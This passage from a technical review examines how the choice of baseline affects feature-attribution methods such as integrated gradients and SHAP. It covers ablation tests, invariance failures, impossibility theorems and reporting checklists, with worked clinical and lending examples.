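Ren and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against for real images, so they measured how much of the original combinations' effect remained after masking, plus any new effects the masking created, with lower scores being better. On 20 handwritten digits, the mean baseline scored much better than the zero baseline (0.30 against 1.17), but on 20 small colour photographs it scored worse (0.80 against 0.66). The learned baseline had the lowest score on both sets (0.22 and 0.12), as we'd expect,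 since it was trained to reduce nearly the same quantity.

### Newer tests

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a baseline can change a method's score. It uses DiffID, a measure that combines two games. The deletion game starts with the full photograph and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. Its score is the network's average confidence in the label along the way, so a lower score is better. The insertion game starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

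DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. For example, an insertion score of 0.38 and a deletion score of 0.04 give a DiffID of 0.34. A random ranking would get about 0, because adding pixels in random order and removing them in random order produce the same kinds of image in opposite orders.

Kim and colleagues tested three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The first was ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from baseline to input. The other two follow different paths. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral integrated gradients, their own method, adds the picture's broad structure before its fine detail.

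| Method | Black image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline instead of a black image nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients. The best baseline differs from method to method, even with the same network, photographs and measure.

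The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between methods. In the table, the spectral method leads ordinary integrated gradients by 0.189 with a black baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. Kim and colleagues fairly present this as evidence that their method is less sensitive to the baseline. It also means that, on these photographs, ordinary integrated gradients could achieve most of the improvement by switching from a black baseline to a blurred one.

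Sometimes the baseline makes little difference. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity in 140 people, half of whom had depression. They ranked 19 electrodes by importance with integrated gradients, and the order stayed much the same when they replaced a baseline of zeros with an alternative. They describe the alternative in the methods section as random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, but in the results section as a baseline specific to each person.

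If the alternative baseline was noise, the stable ranking is easy to explain. The study standardized each electrode's signal, so the zeros and the noise had the same average. It also discarded the signs of the attributions and averaged their sizes over time and many people. Changing the baseline could therefore reverse the signs of many individual attributions without changing the ranking.

Deep SHAP, run with 40 training recordings as baselines, agreed much less with integrated gradients. In the climate experiment, these two methods gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline. Part of the disagreement about electrodes may therefore come from the baselines rather than the methods.

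### The replacement value picks the winner

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how the replacement value affects ablation tests. They proved that even for a linear model, the best-scoring attribution method depends on the replacement value.

Suppose a deletion test replaces removed features with zero, and the model is linear, F(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b. Removing feature i lowers the output by w_i x_i. The deletion score adds up the model's outputs after each removal. The first feature removed is missing from all n of these outputs, the second from n − 1, and so on, so removing the features with the largest w_i x_i first makes the total as low as possible. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both rank the features in exactly this order, so they get the best possible score.

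If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the score changes by w_i/2 on average, whatever the value of x_i, because the noise averages ½. The best order then depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best on this test, since both return the weights of a linear model.

They have the order backwards. Positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so starting with the most negative weight makes the score fall fastest. Their main point still holds, because a ranking by w_i x_i is the best possible under one replacement and can be far from the best under the other.

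The same reasoning works for any fixed replacement value b_i. Replacing x_i with b_i lowers a linear model's score by w_i(x_i − b_i), which is feature i's attribution against the baseline b. So no ranking can do better in a deletion test than ranking features by their attributions, with the test's replacement values as the baseline.

We can check this with the intensive-care patient, whose score is 0.8. The table shows the score after replacing one blood result.

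| Replacement values | After replacing creatinine | After replacing lactate | Better to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | −0.2 | −1.2 | Lactate |
| Hospital average | 1.2 | −0.2 | Lactate |
| Nearest boundary point (in mg/dL and mmol/L) | 0.16 | 0.64 | Creatinine |

The nearest-boundary baseline ranks creatinine first, so it does best on the test that uses boundary values. The expert and average baselines rank lactate first, so they do better on the other two tests. These results don't show which baseline is best for the patient or the doctor.

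This may explain some of the earlier results. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test blurred pixels. If the noise in Haug and colleagues' test was centred on zero, replacing a standardized feature with noise was equivalent, on average, to replacing it with its mean. That would have favoured baselines near the mean, which were among those that did well. A matching baseline probably has an advantage, though it isn't certain to do best because real networks aren't linear.

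The table also shows a general limit of ablation tests, which use only the order of the features. The expert and average baselines tie in every row because both put lactate first, yet the expert baseline gives creatinine +1.0 and the average baseline gives it −0.4. An ablation test of this patient can't detect that disagreement, even though it is the one most likely to mislead a doctor.

Picard and colleagues found the same instability in large networks. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, using replacements such as zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking from the deletion game depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could probably find one that put a preferred method first.

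The insertion game gave steadier rankings, but for a bad reason. It starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, unlike anything in the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from stages where the image was still far from realistic. Picard and colleagues think methods score well mostly by getting the network out of this state quickly.

DiffID subtracts one game from the other, which Kim and colleagues say cancels distortions caused by altered images. But Picard and colleagues tested a measure with the same formula on 14,000 explanations and found that its rankings still changed with the replacement value, so the subtraction doesn't solve the problem. An earlier study had found the measure stable, but Picard and colleagues suspect this was because the study used only replacements that remove little information. Kim and colleagues don't say which replacement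 value they used in the DiffID test, so we can't tell whether it favoured the blurred baseline.

### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information from the image while keeping the image realistic to the network. They measured how much information a replacement removed by how far the network's scores fell as more of the image was replaced. They measured realism by comparing the network's internal response to the altered image with its response to the most similar training image.

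None of the existing replacements did well at both removing information and keeping the image realistic. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Even when a replacement covered the whole photograph, the network often still made a confident prediction, so an image that looks empty to a person may not work as an empty input for a network.

Using a generator to fill in the gaps doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a network recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. The attributions correctly highlight the snow, so the test removes it. But a generator that fills the gap based on the rest of the picture will probably add more snow, so the network's confidence won't fall and the test will give a correct explanation a low score. The generated healthy scans described earlier carry a similar risk.

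Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the photograph. They propose generating one image for each network:

1. Start with the average strengths of the coarse and fine patterns in the dataset, and keep these strengths fixed.
2. Adjust how the patterns line up until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible.
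3. Use the resulting image to replace pixels in every photograph.

When the last layer receives no activations, only its constant terms determine the output. The generated images differed greatly between networks, and they balanced removing information with staying realistic better than commonly used replacements did. Picard and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the search might not find the best possible image.

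This remedy reduces the technical problem, but it also assumes a particular baseline. It defines absence as whatever produces no activity before the last layer, which is not a decision threshold, a healthy patient or an average. In a linear model, attributions measured against the generated image would get the best score in a test that uses that image. The remedy is therefore better suited to comparing methods that share a baseline than to comparing baselines.

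### Choosing the baseline to suit the test

*BEE* (baseline exploration-exploitation; Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) responds to the disagreement between tests by choosing, for each test, the baseline that scores best on it. It uses five types of baseline: constants, blurred copies, uniform noise, noise around the original, and training images. It applies them to the network's internal layers.

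During training, the program picks a type of baseline for an image, makes an attribution map and scores the map on the chosen measure. A good score makes the program more likely to pick the same type for similar images. To explain a new image, it draws several baselines, makes a map from each and keeps the map with the best score. Training can optionally continue on the new image.

Barkan and colleagues report that BEE beat 13 other explanation methods on all eight of their measures, across five network architectures. But BEE selects each map using the same measure that is later used to score it, so the result is weak evidence that its maps describe the network more accurately. It is better evidence for Barkan and colleagues' other claim, that different baselines score best on different measures.

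The approach could also give two hospitals different explanations for the same network and the same scan if they chose different measures. Each would still have to justify its measure, which is no easier than justifying a baseline. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk is higher than a healthy person's needs a baseline that represents a healthy person, even if a noise baseline scores better.

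### No test of all three

None of these tests compares a decision-boundary baseline, an expert reference and an average value on the same model, so they don't establish that any one of the three is better than the other two. The test by Izzo and colleagues comes closest but has no expert reference. The ImageNet localization test compared a boundary baseline with zeros. The medical imaging tests compared averages with healthy versions of patients but included no boundary baseline.

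A fair test would have to vary the replacement value as well as the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* called for this kind of comparison in 2020. Three baselines and three matching replacements would give nine results. If each baseline won only with its own replacement, the test would show little beyond the arithmetic above. If one baseline also did well with the other two replacements, that would be evidence that it ranks features more reliably. Researchers would still need a separate way to judge the signs and sizes of the attributions, such as checking whether doctors who see them answer questions about the model correctly.

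## Is dependence on the baseline a defect?

If tests can't pick out the right baseline, an explanation that changes with the baseline may look unreliable. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) make this objection precise by arguing that a change that doesn't affect a model's predictions shouldn't affect the explanation either. They call this requirement *input invariance* and show that attributions with a fixed baseline can violate it.

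### Shifting every input

Take a single linear unit with the output w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Add the same list of numbers m to every input, and change the constant from b to b − w·m. The new output is

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The weights, slopes and output are the same as before. If this unit is in the first layer of a network, the later layers receive the same values, so the whole network behaves identically.

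With a fixed baseline x', integrated gradients gives feature i an attribution of w_i(x_i − x'_i) before the shift and w_i(x_i + m_i − x'_i) after it, a change of w_i m_i. If we shift the baseline too, m_i cancels and the attribution stays the same.

Suppose the hospital's software starts subtracting 1 mg/dL from creatinine before storing it. The constant in the intensive-care model, f = 2c + l − 5, then becomes −3, and the patient with a creatinine of 1.4 and a lactate of 3.0 still scores 0.8.

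| Creatinine baseline | Attribution before | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|
| The number 0 both times | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| A healthy 0.9, stored as −0.1 after the change | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Kindermans and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits. One network received pixels between 0 and 1, and the other received the same pixels with 1 subtracted. Plain gradients were identical for the two networks, but gradient-times-input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline each gave different results from one network to the other.

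The two explanations ought to differ, because one compares the digit with a black page and the other with a white page. The pen strokes are white, so zero means black in the first network and white in the second, whose inputs are shifted by −1. Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest value in the data, because that value moved from 0 to −1 with the rest of the data. It failed again when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, because the baseline stayed uniform.

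The three main alternatives to a zero baseline all pass this test if we apply them consistently. The mean of the data shifts with the data, and an expert's normal value can be converted like any other measurement. The nearest point on the decision boundary also shifts with the data, because adding a constant doesn't change distances, though changing the units does. The experiment is therefore a good argument against defining a baseline as a fixed number, but a weak one against baselines in general.

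Kindermans and colleagues also used the shift to forge an explanation. They drew a cat by hand and chose the shift so that the attributions for one digit would form the cat:

m_i = s_i/g_i − x_i

Here s_i is the attribution they wanted for pixel i and g_i is the slope. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared with gradient-times-input and with integrated gradients from either a zero or a black baseline. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, which computes its reference from the covariance of the data. Adding a constant doesn't change that covariance.

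The same formula could also make the patient's creatinine appear to contribute nothing. If the software subtracts 1.4, making the creatinine input 0, and the constant becomes −2.2, the score is still 0.8, but gradient-times-input attributes 0 to creatinine. Anyone would notice a cat in an explanation of a handwritten digit, but Kindermans and colleagues worry that nobody would notice a similar manipulation in a model for language or audio. It seems no easier to notice in a table of blood results.

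### Features that match the baseline

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, prove that the blind spot at the baseline's own value affects a whole family of methods. Suppose a method's attributions have the form

φ_i = (x_i − x'_i) × K_i(f, x, x')

where K can be any function at all. A feature with x_i = x'_i then gets zero, even if it is the main reason for the prediction. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all have this form, and a separate theorem covers baseline Shapley values. Changing K can't help, because K is multiplied by zero.

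Averaging over baselines doesn't always help either. If the multiplier K doesn't depend on the baseline, as Hsieh and colleagues assume for layer-wise relevance propagation, the average is just (x_i − the mean baseline value) × K_i, so a feature at the mean gets zero attribution. Expected gradients avoids this automatic zero because its slopes depend on the baseline it draws, but Hsieh and colleagues point out that values close to the reference data still get lower attributions.

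It is fair to call dependence on the baseline a bias if attributions are supposed to show how heavily a model relies on each feature. It isn't a bias if someone wants to know why two inputs get different scores, because a feature that is the same in both can't explain the difference.

Hsieh and colleagues propose an alternative with no reference value. They look for the smallest change to a chosen set of features that gives the input a different label. The set is important if a small change to it is enough, and if only a large change to the other features would change the label when the set is held fixed. In insertion and deletion tests, integrated gradients and SHAP with zero baselines did much worse when the tests replaced features with values far from zero. The new method stayed near the top with every replacement value used.

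Looking for the smallest change that flips the label removes the baseline, but someone still has to choose how to scale the features, because the distance to the decision boundary depends on that scaling. The method also selects and ranks features instead of giving signed contributions that add up to a difference in score.

### Choosing a baseline for its answer

Anyone can remove a feature from an explanation by setting its baseline value equal to its actual value, and can make that choice sound reasonable.

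Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = 0.05 × income − 1.5 × district − 2, where income is in thousands of dollars and district is 1 for people who live in a certain part of town and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves scores above 0. An applicant from the district who earns $45,000 scores −1.25 and is refused. The same applicant would score +0.25 and get the loan if they lived anywhere else in town.

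| Baseline | Income | District | Score | Income's attribution | District's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant from elsewhere | 60 | 0 | +1.0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Average approved applicant from the district | 80 | 1 | +0.5 | −1.75 | 0 |

With the second baseline, the lender can report that low income was the only reason for the refusal. Every number is correct, and completeness holds. The lender could even cite Sundararajan and Najmi's advice to compare applicants with people who share the features they can't change.

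The closest documented cases come from research. One is the cat example, although Kindermans and colleagues changed how the data were coded as well as the baseline. Barkan and colleagues' BEE openly picks whichever baseline gives the best test score. Sarpong and Commey describe a related attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that SHAP creates by mixing feature values, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. These cases show that people can manipulate explanations, but not how often lenders or hospitals do. That would be hard to learn from the explanations alone, because an attribution chart looks equally convincing whether or not someone picked the baseline to produce it.

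### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make the most general criticism in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model behaves near the actual input, for example whether the score would rise if this patient's creatinine rose slightly.

Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. *Linear* here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

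The argument is easiest to see in models that use only creatinine. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the score at the patient's value minus the score at the baseline. Suppose the patient is at 1.4, the baseline is 0.9, and a doctor wants to know what happens between 1.2 and 1.6. Here are three invented models, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1.2 | Score at 1.4 | Score at 1.6 | Attribution |
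|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +1.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −1.0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but more creatinine raises the score in A and lowers it in B. A and C are identical throughout the range the doctor cares about, but have opposite attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models always exist if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. In such a class, any attribution can occur with any behaviour near the input. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell A from B, so no rule for interpreting it can guarantee a success rate better than a coin toss on both.

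This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that attributions are usually no better than random guessing, or that they are wrong about the comparison with the baseline. Every complete and linear method gives the same attributions for A, B and C, so the result also doesn't show that attribution methods must disagree with one another, which is how Sarpong and Commey read it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form f = ax^n − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models if the average of x^n over the baseline is between ½ and 1. This is true if the baseline values average zero, but not for every baseline that meets the condition. For example, with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the slope is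 2a − 1. Their signs differ only if a is between 0.50 and about 0.56, which happens in roughly 2% of the models.

Their experiments are more worrying for everyday use. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than a baseline of zeros, which here meant the mean of the data, but both were often near chance. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though no method did well on images.

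The theorem applies only if at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, so a closer baseline can avoid it. If the doctor moves the baseline from 0.9 to 1.3, which is inside the range, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2, so the attribution now distinguishes them. Of the three main candidates, the nearest boundary point is the most likely to be this close, but it isn't always close enough. For the patient in the earlier table, it has a creatinine of 1.08, which is outside the range.

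Even with a close baseline, the attribution compares only two points, and the score could rise and fall between them. For a single feature, the comparison amounts to running the model again with a slightly different value, which is roughly what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They prove that enough random queries reveal whether a model is sensitive to a feature, as long as the model's output can't change too abruptly. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works best for narrow questions.

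None of the usual baselines therefore makes attributions a reliable guide to small changes, although people use them this way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on clinical trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, but this problem doesn't come from the baseline.

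### Different questions, different answers

Mamalakis and colleagues consider dependence on the baseline useful rather than a defect, because scientists can choose different baselines to investigate different questions. They call attribution ill-defined until someone names a baseline. Higgs and colleagues similarly write that "neither picture is wrong" about two maps made with different baselines.

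This is a good answer to the objection that the attributions are inconsistent. The intensive-care patient's creatinine is above normal but below the hospital average, so the sign of its attribution should change when the baseline changes from the normal value to the average.

Cui and Fan compare the baseline to the ground, which people normally use as the reference for a car's speed. The analogy is helpful, but it makes changing baselines look simpler than it is. Someone who knows a car's speed relative to the ground can work out its speed relative to a train. Attributions convert this easily only in linear models. In such a model, the patient's creatinine gets +1.0 against the healthy baseline and a healthy person's gets −1.4 against the hospital average, so the patient's must get 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4 against the average.

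For the product x_1x_2, this fails. Going straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½, as before, but stopping at (1, 0) on the way gives all the credit to x_2, although the total is 1 either way. Without access to the model, a loan applicant who receives attributions against one baseline therefore can't generally work out the attributions against another.

The defence also assumes that somebody chose the question, but often nobody did, because the software set the baseline to zero by default. Mamalakis and colleagues concede this and say that geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline. Sarpong and Commey sensibly propose counting dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one attribution as definitive.

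That rule deals with hidden defaults, but the lender can state the baseline, admit that others exist, and still mislead the applicant about why the loan was refused. Different baselines do answer different questions, but the lender has chosen a question whose answer leaves out the district.

### Averaging, several baselines and other paths

Averaging over many baselines means choosing a population instead of a single input. If the lender averaged over every approved applicant from the district, the district would still get zero attribution.

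Averaging across different kinds of baseline is worse. For the intensive-care patient, the average attributions over the expert, hospital and nearest-boundary baselines are about +0.41 for creatinine and +1.05 for lactate. Because the model is linear, these equal the attributions against a single baseline with a creatinine of 1.19 and a lactate of 1.95. Nobody wanted a comparison with that baseline, and the average hides that creatinine's attribution changes sign depending on the baseline.

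Reporting the baselines side by side keeps that information. A doctor can see that lactate raised the score in all three comparisons and creatinine in only two, and an applicant who saw both rows of the lender's table would notice the district. The drawbacks are the extra reading and the need to choose which baselines to include. Almost no conclusion holds for every possible baseline. For example, a lactate baseline of 5 would make lactate's attribution negative, so each baseline in the report needs a justification.

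Other methods change the path from the baseline to the input. Spectral integrated gradients, for example, made test scores less sensitive to the baseline. But every path still starts at a baseline, and the total attribution depends only on the two endpoints. In a linear model, the path doesn't even affect each feature's share of that total, because the slope is the same everywhere. A different path can reduce the damage from strange intermediate images, but the user then has to justify the choice of path as well.

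### Stating the baseline and its output

The easiest remedy is to state which baseline was used. In a May 2026 paper, Cui and Fan criticize several popular methods for making this impossible. LayerCAM, ODAM and Difference Map explain image models by multiplying gradients by activations in an inner layer, which implicitly compares those activations with zero. But Cui and Fan point out that no clear and unique input image corresponds to zero activations in that layer, so a user can't say what the original image is being compared with.

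They solve this by choosing an input image, running it through the network, and using the resulting activations as the baseline for the inner layer. They then apply integrated gradients between these activations and those of the image being explained. Any input image is allowed, but they use an all-zero one and treat it as black, which it isn't if the program first subtracts the average colour.

Cui and Fan judge methods by *attribution error*, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output from the baseline. On 1,194 photographs, the error for class probabilities was 0.98 with ODAM and 0.03 with their method. Their method took about 36 minutes, and ODAM took about 3. They admit that the comparison isn't strictly appropriate, because the methods use different baselines.

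They also want attribution error to replace ablation tests. This goes too far, because attribution error measures only completeness. A method that attributed the entire change in output to the top left pixel of every photograph would have an error of zero.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist, published in July 2026, asks for much more. It has ten items in three groups:

- **The question:** the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed, and the baseline or set of baselines.
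- **The method:** how absent features are filled in, the path or sampling scheme, which axioms hold, and the size of any approximation error.
- **The evidence:** whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomized, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

Researchers who use a set of baselines should also state its source and how many samples they drew. One worked example, for a credit-risk model, lists 1,000 samples from the training data. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

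Following it would largely solve the problem of hidden defaults. But it leaves out the model's output at the baseline, which readers need to tell how large a difference the attributions explain. Cui and Fan print this output under their examples. It is especially informative for their object detector, which draws boxes even on a black image.

The checklist also doesn't require researchers to explain why they chose the baseline, or to say whether they chose it before seeing the results. Requiring both would make it harder to choose a baseline for the result it gives. A lender that has to set its rule for choosing baselines in advance can't pick a convenient one for each applicant. The rule could still compare all applicants with others from their own district, so an auditor would need to rerun the model with a baseline from elsewhere.
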